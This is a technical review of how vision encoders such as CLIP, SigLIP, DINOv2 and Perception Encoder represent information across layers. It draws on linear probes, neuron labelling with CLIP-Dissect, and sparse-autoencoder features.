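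*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) used linear probes at every layer of several vision models to classify three sets of images, including one of small pictures of objects and one of dishes of food. Accuracy rose gradually with depth in every model except iGPT, which learns by predicting an image piece by piece. In iGPT, the category information became easier to read at first, then hard to read again about halfway through the layers.

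### Spatial tasks in Perception Encoder

Bolya and colleagues report the widest set of readouts. They tested the layers of their largest Perception Encoder, which has 50 layers and 1.9 billion parameters, one by one with its weights frozen. For comparison, they did the same with large versions of DINOv2 and of AIMv2, an encoder that learns by captioning.

Most of their readouts were far more powerful than a linear probe:

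- For classification, they trained a transformer block that learns which patches to attend to.
- For detection, which means drawing a box around each object, they trained a full detection network, Mask R-CNN, on top of the frozen layer.
- For depth estimation, which means predicting how far each point in the picture is from the camera, they trained a decoder network called DPT.
- For grounding, which means locating the object that a phrase refers to, they fine-tuned a language model on the layer's vectors.
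- For tracking an object through a video, they trained nothing. The method follows the object by looking for patches with similar vectors from frame to frame.

AIMv2 did best at answering questions about images, and DINOv2 did well on the spatial tasks. Surprisingly, Perception Encoder's intermediate layers came close to AIMv2 on question answering and to DINOv2 on the spatial tasks, although the encoder was trained only to match whole images and videos with captions. In almost all cases, however, its performance dropped quickly toward the last layer. Detection and depth estimation peaked around layer 40 and tracking around layer 32. The paper describes grounding from the last layer as "abysmal". The drop was smaller for tasks that resemble the encoder's training.

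In a second set of measurements, Bolya and colleagues included OpenAI's CLIP and SigLIP 2. They also replaced detection with segmentation (assigning a category to every pixel), which they tested with a linear probe. Each cell below gives the best score, the layer where it occurred, and the score at the last layer. Higher scores are better for tracking and segmentation. The depth scores are typical errors, so lower is better.

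| Encoder (layers) | Tracking | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (24) | 39.4 at 17; last 37.1 | 39.4 at 19; last 38.3 | 0.366 at 19; last 0.397 |
| SigLIP 2 So400M (27) | 51.4 at 15; last 45.3 | 44.0 at 24; last 42.9 | 0.306 at 25; last 0.329 |
| Perception Encoder G (50) | 56.8 at 32; last 42.8 | 41.5 at 44; last 38.6 | 0.249 at 39; last 0.309 |
| AIMv2-3B (24) | 54.7 at 13; last 29.3 | 41.6 at 20; last 31.9 | 0.311 at 16; last 0.326 |
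| DINOv2-g (40) | 58.5 at 40; last 58.5 | 48.7 at 37; last 48.4 | 0.279 at 27; last 0.290 |

The encoders received pictures of different sizes (224 pixels on a side for CLIP, 448 or 512 for the others), so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. CLIP's curve has the same shape as Perception Encoder's but is much flatter. From its best layer to its last, CLIP loses 2.3 points on tracking and its depth error grows by 8%, while Perception Encoder loses 14 points and its error grows by 24%. Perception Encoder drops further because its middle layers are much better than CLIP's, and its last layer is no worse than CLIP's on any of these tasks. The claim that the best features are not at the output therefore also holds for the original CLIP, but the gap is small.

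### Whether the last layers act as a decoder

Bolya and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs because the last layers act as a "decoder". On this account, the encoder first builds generally useful features, then uses its final layers to assemble the single vector that the training loss depends on. In the process, much of the information a detector needs becomes harder to extract.

Their main evidence is a series of smaller, 24-layer models. They started from a standard CLIP recipe, changed it one step at a time, and measured detection at every second layer. The best layer gained almost 10 points on the standard detection score over the series. The last layer stopped improving after the first change, which was to train on small pictures first and larger ones later. Larger batches and a different optimizer with a higher learning rate both help the model fit the contrastive loss, but they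 did not improve detection. In the final model, they estimated that the decoder is six layers long. Since they sampled only even layers, five or seven would fit about as well.

In the 50-layer model, tracking peaks at layer 32, depth at 39, segmentation at 44, and answering questions through a language model at 47. If there were a distinct decoder, one would instead expect spatial information to become harder to read from roughly the same layer on, whatever the task. Bolya and colleagues also give a second boundary for this model. Up to layer 32, patches attend mostly to their surroundings. At layer 33, several background tokens suddenly become "global tokens", to which every other token attends. The paper calls layers 33 to 50 an 18-layer decoder.

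The global tokens explain the tracking result well, because tracking relies entirely on patches having distinct local vectors. They don't explain the other results, since readouts for depth and detection keep improving for several layers after the global tokens appear. A trained readout can presumably use what those tokens collect. The encoder therefore seems to start gathering global information well before most spatial information becomes harder to read. This looks more like a gradual change than a switch from encoding to decoding.

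A simpler explanation for the original CLIP is that it doesn't use the last layer's patch tokens, so training doesn't constrain them and they may deteriorate. But this can only explain a decline at the last layer, and CLIP's scores start to fall earlier, after peaking at layers 17 to 19 of 24. It also doesn't apply to Perception Encoder, which pools the patch tokens to form its output. When Bolya and colleagues added this pooling step to their 24-layer models, the best layer for detection moved deeper, as the decoder account would predict, since the pooling step can do some of the work of assembling the embedding.

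A more general explanation is that the last layers of any network specialise in whatever its training rewards. AIMv2 is trained to produce captions rather than a single embedding for matching, yet its tracking score falls by almost half between layer 13 and layer 24. DINOv2, whose training does reward accurate patch vectors, barely declines on the spatial tasks, but it does decline on reading text in images, where it peaks in the middle of the network. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) reports a similar drop in a 12-layer transformer whose final layer it describes as class-specific. A linear probe's average error in estimating distance was 0.88 metres at layer 8 and 0.99 metres at layer 12, compared with about 1.07 for random weights. Under this explanation, the decoder account describes the special case where the training reward depends on one vector.

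Bolya and colleagues also tried to move the useful features to the end of the network. They trained the last layer of a copy of Perception Encoder to reproduce the vectors from the original's layer 41. That layer then performed well on detection, depth and segmentation, but not on tracking. When they added a second training signal from SAM 2.1, a model that outlines objects, its tracking score rose to 61.5, higher than that of any layer in the original. The last layers can therefore keep spatial detail, and the contrastive objective causes them to lose it.

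In CLIP-B, a 12-layer model, most of the conversion of image content into a form comparable with words happens in the last layer, as measured in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026). The paper uses cosine similarity to compare vectors for 200 class names with vectors for the classes at nine depths. The right class was among the ten closest matches for 5.5% of the names at the next-to-last layer and 85.5% at the last, with 1% expected by chance. In SigLIP2-B the conversion is more spread out, with 46.5% at the next-to-last layer and 63.0% at the last. Earlier layers may still contain information about categories that this measure misses. A linear probe can learn whatever coordinates a layer uses, but cosine similarity is high only if both vectors already use the same ones.

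### Directions without objects

Detection and segmentation involve familiar objects, so a readout can score well partly by relying on where cups and tables usually are. In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) instead used pictures without objects, each showing a cloud of 30 to 60 blue points and a red copy that was shifted, rescaled or rotated. They trained linear probes at every layer of five encoders to identify the direction of the change, its size, and the type of coordinate grid behind the points.

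In DINOv2-large and SigLIP-large, which both have 24 layers, spatial information was most readable between layers 11 and 20. The probe for direction reached 85.4% in both, at layer 16 in DINOv2 and layer 11 in SigLIP. CLIP peaked much earlier, at layers 5 to 7 of 24, then declined through the last layer. Its best score was similar, though Gazak and colleagues give it as 81% in one place and 83 to 85% in another. CLIP and SigLIP both learn by matching images with captions, so this training doesn't determine where the peak falls.

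The pooled accuracy of about 85% combines results that differ sharply by type of transformation. Across the encoders, probes identified the direction of shifts and scale changes with 97 to 100% accuracy, but the direction of rotations with only 57 to 78%. Guessing between clockwise and counterclockwise would give 50%.

A linear probe could learn the easy cases directly from pixel colours, without any encoder. To tell whether the red cloud lies to the right of the blue one, it can add up the horizontal positions of all red pixels and subtract those of all blue pixels, which is a fixed weighting of the pixel colours. Changes of scale work the same way, with distance from the centre in place of horizontal position. This method doesn't work for rotation, because a rotated cloud covers roughly the same area as before. Detecting rotation requires matching each red point to its blue counterpart.

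The first layers need to do very little to make the direction of a shift readable, even though it looks like a high-level relation between two things because it stays the same whatever the pattern of points. The high scores are therefore better evidence that encoders preserve layout than that they compute relations. All five encoders do much worse when the task requires computation.

### Colour, light and content in photographs

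Perceived colour and lighting are closer to low-level features than to scene content, so they might be most readable in the first few layers. Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, tested this on photographs that people had rated for eleven attributes and for overall quality. They used the image encoders of two chatbot families, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. Both encoders derive from SigLIP. At each layer, they averaged the tokens and fitted a linear regression to the ratings. They scored each regression by the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings, which is 1 if the two put the photographs in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated.

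The table gives the best correlation and, in brackets, the layer where it occurred. Layers are numbered from 0, so the last is 23 in the two smaller Qwen models and 26 in the others.

| Attribute | Qwen3-VL 2B | Qwen3-VL 4B | Qwen3-VL 8B | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid colour | 0.72 (12) | 0.72 (13) | 0.72 (13) | 0.70 (13) |
| Light | 0.49 (15) | 0.50 (12) | 0.50 (14) | 0.47 (10) |
| Depth of field | 0.53 (9) | 0.53 (9) | 0.54 (12) | 0.51 (10) |
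| Object | 0.71 (13) | 0.71 (23) | 0.71 (15) | 0.69 (15) |
| Content | 0.62 (23) | 0.62 (23) | 0.61 (26) | 0.58 (26) |
| Overall score | 0.71 (23) | 0.71 (23) | 0.70 (22) | 0.67 (25) |

Colour, light and depth of field (how much of the picture is in focus) can be read best around the middle layers in every encoder, and content and the overall score at or near the last layer. This order fits the common account, but the first three peak later than that account suggests, probably because they are judgements about a whole photograph. Vividness, for example, depends on how the colours across a picture compare, which can't be judged from a single patch.

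The location of a peak can be misleading when the curve is nearly flat. The attribute "object" peaks at layer 13 in one Qwen encoder and layer 23 in another, though the correlations match to two decimals. The agreement across encoders on vivid colour and content is more informative than any single peak layer. Ryu and Yanaka also ran the test on two sizes of DINOv3, which learns without captions. Vivid colour again peaked before content, at layers 3 and 10 compared with layers 12 and 17.

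### Objects and scenes

According to the common account, these encoders also represent objects in earlier layers than whole scenes. Probing every layer of the same encoder for both object categories and types of place would test this. The object labels could come from ImageNet, for example, and the place labels from Places365 or SUN397. No one seems to have published such a comparison for a caption-trained encoder.

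The nearest evidence comes from *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for choosing a few layers of an encoder and classifying from all of them together. The method starts with the layer that best predicts the labels, then adds layers that capture label information the chosen ones miss, penalizing layers that repeat the others or whose variance lies in only a few directions. On a 12-layer CLIP model, using three layers instead of just the last one raised accuracy from 65.7% to 72.1% on SUN397, a dataset of places, and from 89.2% to 90.9% on Mini-ImageNet, a dataset of objects.

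Adding the earlier layers removed 19% of the remaining errors for places and 16% for objects, so scenes seem to depend on earlier layers only slightly more than objects do. Accuracy rose more for places, but accuracy on Mini-ImageNet had much less room to rise. The gains also come partly from the combined classifier having more weights.

The method picked layers 4, 5 and 6 of CLIP for telling car models apart, but layers 8, 9 and 10 for telling bird species apart. Because the layers vary this much among kinds of objects, comparing one object dataset with one scene dataset couldn't settle whether objects can be read from earlier layers than scenes. A convincing comparison would need to label the same photographs for both objects and scenes. It would also need to include unusual pairings, such as a bathtub in a garden, because otherwise a probe for "bathroom" may only be detecting bathtubs.

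### Which curves rise, peak or fall

Texture is a standard example of a low-level feature, but it's often easier to read from deep layers than from earlier ones, so late layers don't seem to move away from low-level features in general. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) trained linear classifiers on an early, a middle and a deep layer of several vision models to predict the classes of DTD, a collection of textures with labels like "striped" and "dotted". The deep layer did best in every model except iGPT. The classifiers did not transfer well to altered versions of the textures, so they probably relied in part on details of the training images. In CLIP, the last layer alone doesn't give the best accuracy on these labels. Batra and colleagues raised accuracy on DTD from 63.0% to 70.9% by combining three layers.

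A texture label is more abstract than the texture itself, since "striped" covers zebras, shirts and awnings, and the word also appears in captions. Distance from the camera is abstract in that it doesn't depend on an object's colour or the light, but its curve peaks before the last layer in every encoder that Bolya and colleagues measured. How abstract a property is therefore doesn't predict the shape of its curve very well.

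| Shape | Property | Encoders and layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to the end | Object category | SigLIP 2, through layer 26 |
| | Match with class names | CLIP-B, almost entirely in the last layer |
| | Rated content, overall quality | Encoders of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, at or near the last layer |
| Peaks late, then dips | Segmentation | CLIP 19 of 24, SigLIP 2 24 of 27, Perception Encoder 44 of 50 |
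| | Distance | CLIP 19 of 24, SigLIP 2 25 of 27, Perception Encoder 39 of 50 |
| Peaks near the middle | Tracking | CLIP 17 of 24, SigLIP 2 15 of 27, Perception Encoder 32 of 50 |
| | Vivid colour, light | Encoders of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, layers 10 to 15 |
| Peaks early or in the middle | Direction of a shift, rotation or change of scale | CLIP 5 to 7, SigLIP-large 11 |
| Falls from the start | Exact pixel values | SigLIP 2 |

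How much the property helps with the encoder's training task predicts the shape better. Captions usually name the main objects, often mention what is interesting about a picture, and almost never give distances or outlines. The one experiment that changed the training target while keeping the architecture, Bolya and colleagues' copy of layer 41, is consistent with this.

The evidence thus supports the first premise well for categories, but the premise doesn't hold for all high-level content. Distance and layout, which are part of a full scene description, are easier to read before the last layer. A layer's usefulness also depends on the model that uses its features. *Multimodal Language Models See Better When They Look Shallower* (2025) fed a language model features from each of CLIP's 24 layers and found that deep layers worked best overall, but shallow and middle layers worked better on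 some tasks.

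## What neurons and sparse features respond to at each depth

A probe can only detect properties that a researcher has thought to test for. Another approach is to pick a unit, such as a single neuron, collect the pictures that activate it most, and look for a name that fits them. If high-level content becomes more accessible with depth, early units should get names like "green" or "striped", and late units names like "violin" or "fishing". They broadly do, but most of the names come from automatic methods or from looking at a few pictures, so the strength of this evidence depends on how accurate the names are.

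### Neurons for a subject and its written name

The best-known examples come from the late layers of a CLIP model. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons that respond to one subject in several forms. The "Spider-Man" neuron fires for a photograph of a spider, a picture of the word "spider", and the comic-book hero, whether drawn or in costume. OpenAI's summary compares it to the "Halle Berry" neuron, a cell in the human brain that responds to photographs and sketches of the actress and to her written name, but not to other names.

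Goh and colleagues searched a dataset for the pictures that most activated each neuron, and generated others by adjusting pixels step by step to raise a neuron's activation. This let them readily interpret most of the neurons they studied, including some that responded to art styles, facial expressions and regions of the world. The model was an enlarged ResNet-50, so the results are direct evidence about CLIP's convolutional encoders but not about its transformers.

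These neurons also make CLIP easy to fool. One "finance" neuron responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs, and the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making this neuron fire. Such manipulations, called typographic attacks, need no special equipment, since photographs of handwritten words often work too.

These neurons seem to do more than read words. The finance neuron responds to both dollar signs and a china pig, though dollar signs don't spell "finance" or "piggy bank" and the two pictures have nothing in common at the pixel level. The link must be what the dollar signs stand for, or at least what they usually appear with, so by the definition used here the neuron responds to high-level content. But that content need not be in the scene. A picture of a dog with dollar signs written over it still shows a dog and no piggy bank. A scene description has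 to distinguish things that are present from things that someone has written about, and the finance neuron's activation doesn't separate the two. This is to be expected in a model trained to match pictures with captions, since the word "spider" is likely to appear in the caption of either a spider or a sign that says "spider".

Single neurons also don't account for everything CLIP can recognise. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise San Francisco in their own photographs, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but they found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information lay along a direction involving many neurons, or in some more complicated form.

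### How CLIP-Dissect names a neuron

Naming thousands of neurons by hand is slow, so *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to name them automatically. The method needs a network to examine, a set of unlabeled images, and a list of candidate words, usually the 20,000 most common in English.

1. CLIP turns every picture and every word into a vector, and a table records the dot product of each picture with each word.
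2. The network under examination processes the same pictures. For each neuron, the method records the average activation over each picture.
3. A similarity function compares the neuron's activations with each word's column in the table. The word with the highest score becomes the neuron's label.

The choice of similarity function matters a great deal. Oikarinen and Weng's best one starts by turning the table into probabilities $p(t \mid x)$, the probability CLIP assigns to word $t$ for picture $x$. It also gives each picture a degree of membership $m_k(x)$ in the set of examples that define neuron $k$. Membership is 0.998 for the most activating picture, declines to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. The score is

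$$\mathrm{score}(t, k) = \sum_x \log\bigl(1 + m_k(x)\,[p(t \mid x) - 1]\bigr) - \lambda \log p(t),$$

where $p(t)$ measures how well the word fits the example sets of all the neurons in the layer, on average, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that correction. Without it, words that suit almost any picture would win too often.

If a picture has a membership of 0.98 and CLIP gives the word a probability of 0.5, the picture contributes log 0.51. If the probability were only 0.001, the picture would contribute log 0.021, compared with log 0.001 at full membership. Because the penalty is smaller, one picture that doesn't match a word can't rule it out when the word fits the rest.

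Each neuron in the last layer of an ImageNet classifier stands for a known category, so a label given to the neuron can be checked against it. Given the 1,000 category names as candidates and ImageNet photographs as input, CLIP-Dissect chose the right name for 95% of these neurons in a ResNet-50, compared with 16% for plain cosine similarity.

Neurons in hidden layers have no known correct labels to check against, so two raters looked at the ten most activating images for each of 50 random neurons in each of five layers of two ResNets, and judged whether the label matched. Counting "yes" as 1 and "maybe" as 0.5, the average was 0.655. Oikarinen and Weng summarise this as good descriptions for 55 to 80% of neurons, depending on the layer, though the next-to-last layer of the smaller network scored only 0.41. The earliest layer scored highest, and the middle layers were generally the hardest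 to describe. The raters gave the same answer for 68% of the neurons. In a larger crowdsourced study, the labels averaged 3.57 on a five-point agreement scale, compared with 2.61 for randomly chosen words.

### From colours to objects in four transformers

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, applied CLIP-Dissect to every layer of four vision transformers, using 113,305 pictures and the usual 20,000 words. The models all have 12 layers, with 768 labelled neurons per layer, and differ only in their training. Because many neurons have no simple name, the researchers kept only those whose label scored above the average for their layer, which left about 310 to 330 per layer. With help from two chatbots, they sorted the remaining 1,450 words into categories such as colours, textures and materials, objects and machines, and activities.

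In all four encoders, colours are the largest category of neuron labels in the first layer and almost disappear by the last. Textures and materials are most common in the early and middle layers. Objects, animals and plants are a small share of the labels early on and dominate in late layers. The number of distinct labels grows from fewer than 100 in early layers to about twice as many in late ones. In the first layer of the encoder trained on labelled photographs, 19 neurons have the label "green", whereas labels in late layers rarely occur more than twice.

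| Encoder | Training | Average label score | Differences from the shared pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | Labelled photographs | 0.17 | Tends to have the most distinct labels |
| DINOv2 | Images without text | 0.21 | Places and activities peak in the middle layers; objects rise steeply in the last |
| Masked autoencoder | Filling in hidden patches | 0.17 | Fewest distinct labels; textures and materials take up almost half of the middle layers |
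| CLIP | Captions | 0.17 | Most objects in most layers; activities make up about 25% of late neurons |

Neurons that respond to activities such as "golf" or "cooking" fit the idea that training on captions makes CLIP more sensitive to what people are doing. However, comparing only one encoder of each kind can't separate the effect of the captions from that of the training images.

The number of distinct labels grows partly because English has fewer words for colours than for objects. Across all the encoders, labels for colours used 45 different words, compared with 449 for objects and machines. Two neurons that respond to different arrangements of green share the label "green" and add one distinct label, while neurons for violins and telescopes add two. The category shares are better evidence because they are based on counts of neurons instead of words.

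CLIP-Dissect also tends to choose labels that are too high-level in early layers. Oikarinen and Weng found an early ResNet neuron labelled "zebra" that probably responds to stripes, and another labelled "underwater" that probably responds to blue. People also mislabelled the second neuron this way. The method ignores where in the picture a neuron fires, and CLIP scores the picture as a whole, so it can easily confuse a texture with the object that has it. Some of the few "object" neurons in early layers may therefore respond to colours or textures, which would make those layers even more low-level than they appear and strengthen the common account. In late layers, the same error could make the evidence for that account look stronger than it is, since a neuron that responds to stripes could be counted as an animal neuron.

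CLIP supplies the labels and is also one of the networks under study, so any bias it has towards certain subjects might make its own neurons look especially easy to name. There is no sign of this in the label scores, which are higher for DINOv2 than for CLIP. The move from colours to objects also appears in the three encoders that never saw captions.

Dorszewski and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't use CLIP's labels. They took the five images that most activated each neuron and scored them with a network trained to predict how complex people find an image. The average predicted complexity rose through the layers in every encoder except DINOv2, where it peaked in the middle, dipped, and rose again at the end. Complexity isn't the same as abstraction, though, since a close-up of gravel can look more complex than a single apple on a white table.

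These results all describe the pictures that activate each neuron most strongly. When Oikarinen and Weng sampled pictures from a wider range of activations in their ResNets, labels tended to fit the top 0.1% of pictures well, but many pictures in the top 1% and 5% showed quite different things. Colour labels fit better across the range than object labels. Goh and colleagues also noticed that some neurons respond to different things at medium and strong activations. A label such as "violin" may therefore fit the pictures that activate a late neuron most but poorly describe how the neuron responds to an ordinary picture.

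Fine-tuning may help explain why late neurons specialise. When Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned three of the transformers to classify microscope images of blood cells, the share of neurons for colour and texture rose, and the share for objects, activities, animals and plants fell. As in the probing results, what neurons respond to seems to depend on which features are useful for the training task. For blood cells, these are mostly colour and shape.

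### How a sparse autoencoder works

A transformer's design does not require a concept to correspond to one of its 768 neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, so a typical neuron helps represent many features.

A layer with only two neurons could represent three features by giving each a direction: "red" at (1, 0), "round" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "striped" at (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's activation is 1 for red alone and −0.5 for round or striped alone, so it doesn't correspond to a single feature. A red, round object gives (0.5, 0.87), and the simplest way to build that vector from non-negative amounts of the features is one part red and one part round. If an object were red, round and striped, the three directions would cancel to (0, 0), so a layer can represent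 more features than it has neurons only if few of them occur together.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from the layer's vectors alone. For a token's vector $v$, it computes

$$z = \sigma\bigl(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(v - b)\bigr), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b.$$

The first equation is the encoder. It produces a much longer list $z$ of feature activations, most of which the function $\sigma$ sets to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, one direction per feature, plus a constant $b$. In the classic version, $\sigma$ only removes negative values, and training reduces

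$$L = \lVert v - \hat{v} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activations, so that each vector uses few features. The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

A newer rule, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty by keeping only the $n \times k$ largest activations in a batch of $n$ tokens and setting the others to zero. Each token gets $k$ features on average, but a complicated patch can use more than a plain one. Some features may stop firing during training. An extra term in the loss can reactivate them by training them to reconstruct what the active features missed.

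Nobody chooses the features in advance, but their number, the sparsity rule and the training pictures all affect which ones emerge. The features also have no labels, so a researcher has to look at the pictures that activate each one, as with neurons.

### Sparse features through CLIP's layers

*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) introduces PatchSAE, a method that applies a sparse autoencoder to each of CLIP's patch tokens instead of to one vector for the whole image. Each feature therefore has a separate activation for every patch, so a researcher can map where in the image it fires.

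*VisualScratchpad* used the same approach on layers 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22 of a large CLIP transformer, whose layers are numbered 0 to 23. Each autoencoder expands the layer's 1,024 numbers into 32,768 features. *VisualScratchpad* reports a progression from colours and simple textures to objects and then whole scenes, and notes that this agrees with PatchSAE's findings.

This is the most direct support for the common account in a caption-trained transformer, but it rests on visual inspection. To compare layers, *VisualScratchpad* shows selected features with the images that activate them most. It does not report how many features at each layer respond to colours, objects or scenes. Its agreement with PatchSAE is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the two projects share a method and three authors.

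The neuron labels only partly support the idea that scene features emerge after object features. Dorszewski and colleagues found that the share of CLIP neurons labeled as responding to activities is highest in late layers, which fits the idea that features for events emerge late. But the share labeled as responding to places and buildings stays mostly stable across layers.

*VisualScratchpad* tests whether features affect an output, rather than only inspecting them. The experiments change features at layer 18 and then have LLaVA-Next-8B, a chatbot that uses CLIP's image encoder, respond to the picture. For an underwater photograph, the active features fell into four clusters that matched four topics in the chatbot's caption. Setting one cluster to zero removed only its topic. In another case, the chatbot wrongly answered that an elderly person with a walker was sitting. After two rounds of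 removing features for chairs and sitting, the answer changed to "standing". These are individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often such edits work.

### When a "dog" feature responds to fur

A feature that fires for pictures of dogs might respond to the whole animal or only to a patch of fur, and its most activating pictures would look the same in both cases. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) therefore proposes measuring both what a feature seems to represent and how it depends on its surroundings.

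One way to test whether a feature depends on local content is to enlarge a picture slightly and cut out two overlapping crops, one shifted a single patch down and to the right. The patches in the overlap have identical pixels in both crops, and only their positions in the crop and the strip of picture around the edge differ. A feature that depends on local content should fire on the same patches in both crops.

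To compare the two activation maps, Ro and colleagues rescale each to sum to 1 and compute the earth mover's distance (EMD), the smallest average distance one would have to move the activation to turn one map into the other. They do this for the five pictures that activate a feature most. The Contextual Dependency Score of feature $j$ is

$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5} \mathrm{EMD}\bigl(M_{j,1}^{(m)},\, M_{j,2}^{(m)}\bigr),$$

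where $M_{j,1}^{(m)}$ and $M_{j,2}^{(m)}$ are the rescaled maps for picture $m$, and $D$ is the diagonal of the overlap. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the overlap is 13 by 13 patches, so $D$ is about 18.4. If a feature fires on one patch and that patch never changes, its score is 0. If the activation jumps five patches each time, the score is 0.27.

Most features in the last layer of three CLIP models have low scores, but the score distributions also have separate peaks at higher values. Ro and colleagues interpret low scores as a sign of local information and high scores as a sign of global information. For ViT-B/16, they set the dividing line at 0.14, which corresponds to a shift of about 2.6 patches and puts 7,247 of the 24,576 features in the high group.

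The interpretation of high scores seems sound, but low scores don't show whether a "dog" feature responds to the whole animal or only to fur. A fur detector would stay in place when the crop moved by one patch, and so would a feature that combined evidence from the whole animal but always fired on its head. The score measures whether the location of a response depends on context, not how much of the picture contributes to it. Hiding everything except a patch of fur could distinguish the two kinds of feature.

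### Outlier tokens

Many of the high-scoring features fire on outlier tokens, which are patch tokens with unusually long vectors. These tokens tend to appear on plain background. Earlier research found that they retain little information about their own patch but are useful for classifying the whole image, as though the network had reused an uninformative patch to store global information. They resemble the global tokens that appear midway through Perception Encoder.

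Ro and colleagues measured how many patches the class token's attention moves between the two crops, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. In one ViT-B/16 head that usually attends to meaningful objects, attention on ordinary tokens shifted by an average of 1.365 patches, and attention on outlier tokens by 5.415. Averaged over all heads, the shifts were 2.495 and 5.389. Some of this gap is expected, because attention concentrated on a few tokens can jump further than attention spread over many. But attention on outlier tokens moved more than five patches on a grid 13 patches wide, while the picture moved only one. Whether a patch becomes an outlier clearly depends on more than its content.

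The features follow the same division. In ViT-B/16, the total activation of the high-scoring group averaged 1.66 on ordinary tokens and 83.45 on outliers, while that of the low-scoring group averaged 31.51 and 10.39. Mapping a high-scoring feature back onto the image might highlight a patch of sky unrelated to what the feature represents.

Ro and colleagues tested what each group contributes by subtracting its part of the reconstruction from the patch tokens and training new linear probes on what was left. Higher scores are better on every metric except depth error.

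| CLIP model | Features removed | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 74.8% | 25.9 | 0.884 |
| | High-scoring | 75.5% | 26.0 | 0.862 |
| | Low-scoring | 64.9% | 11.7 | 0.948 |
| ViT-L/14 | None | 80.8% | 26.7 | 0.803 |
| | High-scoring | 81.3% | 26.4 | 0.799 |
| | Low-scoring | 78.3% | 13.9 | 0.888 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | None | 80.7% | 24.9 | 0.806 |
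| | High-scoring | 82.1% | 24.0 | 0.789 |
| | Low-scoring | 82.9% | 15.5 | 0.883 |

Removing the low-scoring features cuts the segmentation score by 38 to 55%, so these features carry much of the information about what is where. Category information is more robust, since a probe on ViT-L/14 loses only 2.5 points even without the features that look like object detectors. Category information must therefore also exist elsewhere, either in the high-scoring features or in the part of each token that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. That part holds 10 to 18% of the variance in these models, and subtracting features leaves it in place.

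In the 336-pixel model, removing either group improves classification, so subtraction must have made the existing information easier to decode with a linear probe. Differences of less than a point are weak evidence because Ro and colleagues report the best of five training runs.

The same division appears in DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and DeiT3, a transformer trained on labelled photographs, so it doesn't depend on captions. For CLIP, all these measurements come from the last layer, so they don't show how the balance of local and global features changes with depth. Another limit is that the original CLIP doesn't use that layer's patch tokens, so removing features from them would leave its image embedding unchanged.

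### Are sparse features better than neurons?

In a small comparison, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) generated a set of pictures to match each of 100 random neurons and 100 random sparse features, then had a model look for a concept shared by the pictures in each set. The model found one for 74% of the features and 28% of the neurons. Because the evaluation was automatic and used generated pictures, it measures how coherent the pictures look, not whether the network uses the concept.

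*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good scores of this sort mean that an autoencoder has found a network's real features. The first test used artificial vectors of 100 numbers, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known random directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as is likely in a real network, four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found mainly the most common directions. If the same holds for CLIP, a dictionary of 32,768 features could reconstruct a layer well and still miss most of its rarer concepts.

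The researchers then trained autoencoders on language models while holding some of the autoencoders' weights at or near random values. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Interpretability was scored by how accurately a language model could use a feature's description to predict where the feature fires, with guessing giving 0.5. Features from the restricted version scored 0.88, and those from normal training scored 0.90. On a test of editing facts in the model's answers, the restricted version scored 0.73 and the normal one 0.72.

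This is stronger evidence against the usual scores than against the features. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, enough to align partly with a real feature. The encoder, which determines when a feature fires, was also trained. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Normal training also did better, by a statistically significant margin, in 20 of 30 comparisons on editing and 21 of 30 on single-feature probing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

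They also compared trained autoencoders for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of a 12-layer CLIP model with autoencoders whose weights were random. They judged the features by eye from ImageNet pictures at different levels of activation. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the trained features weren't always clearly different from the random ones. The middle layers were also the hardest to describe in Oikarinen and Weng's ResNets.

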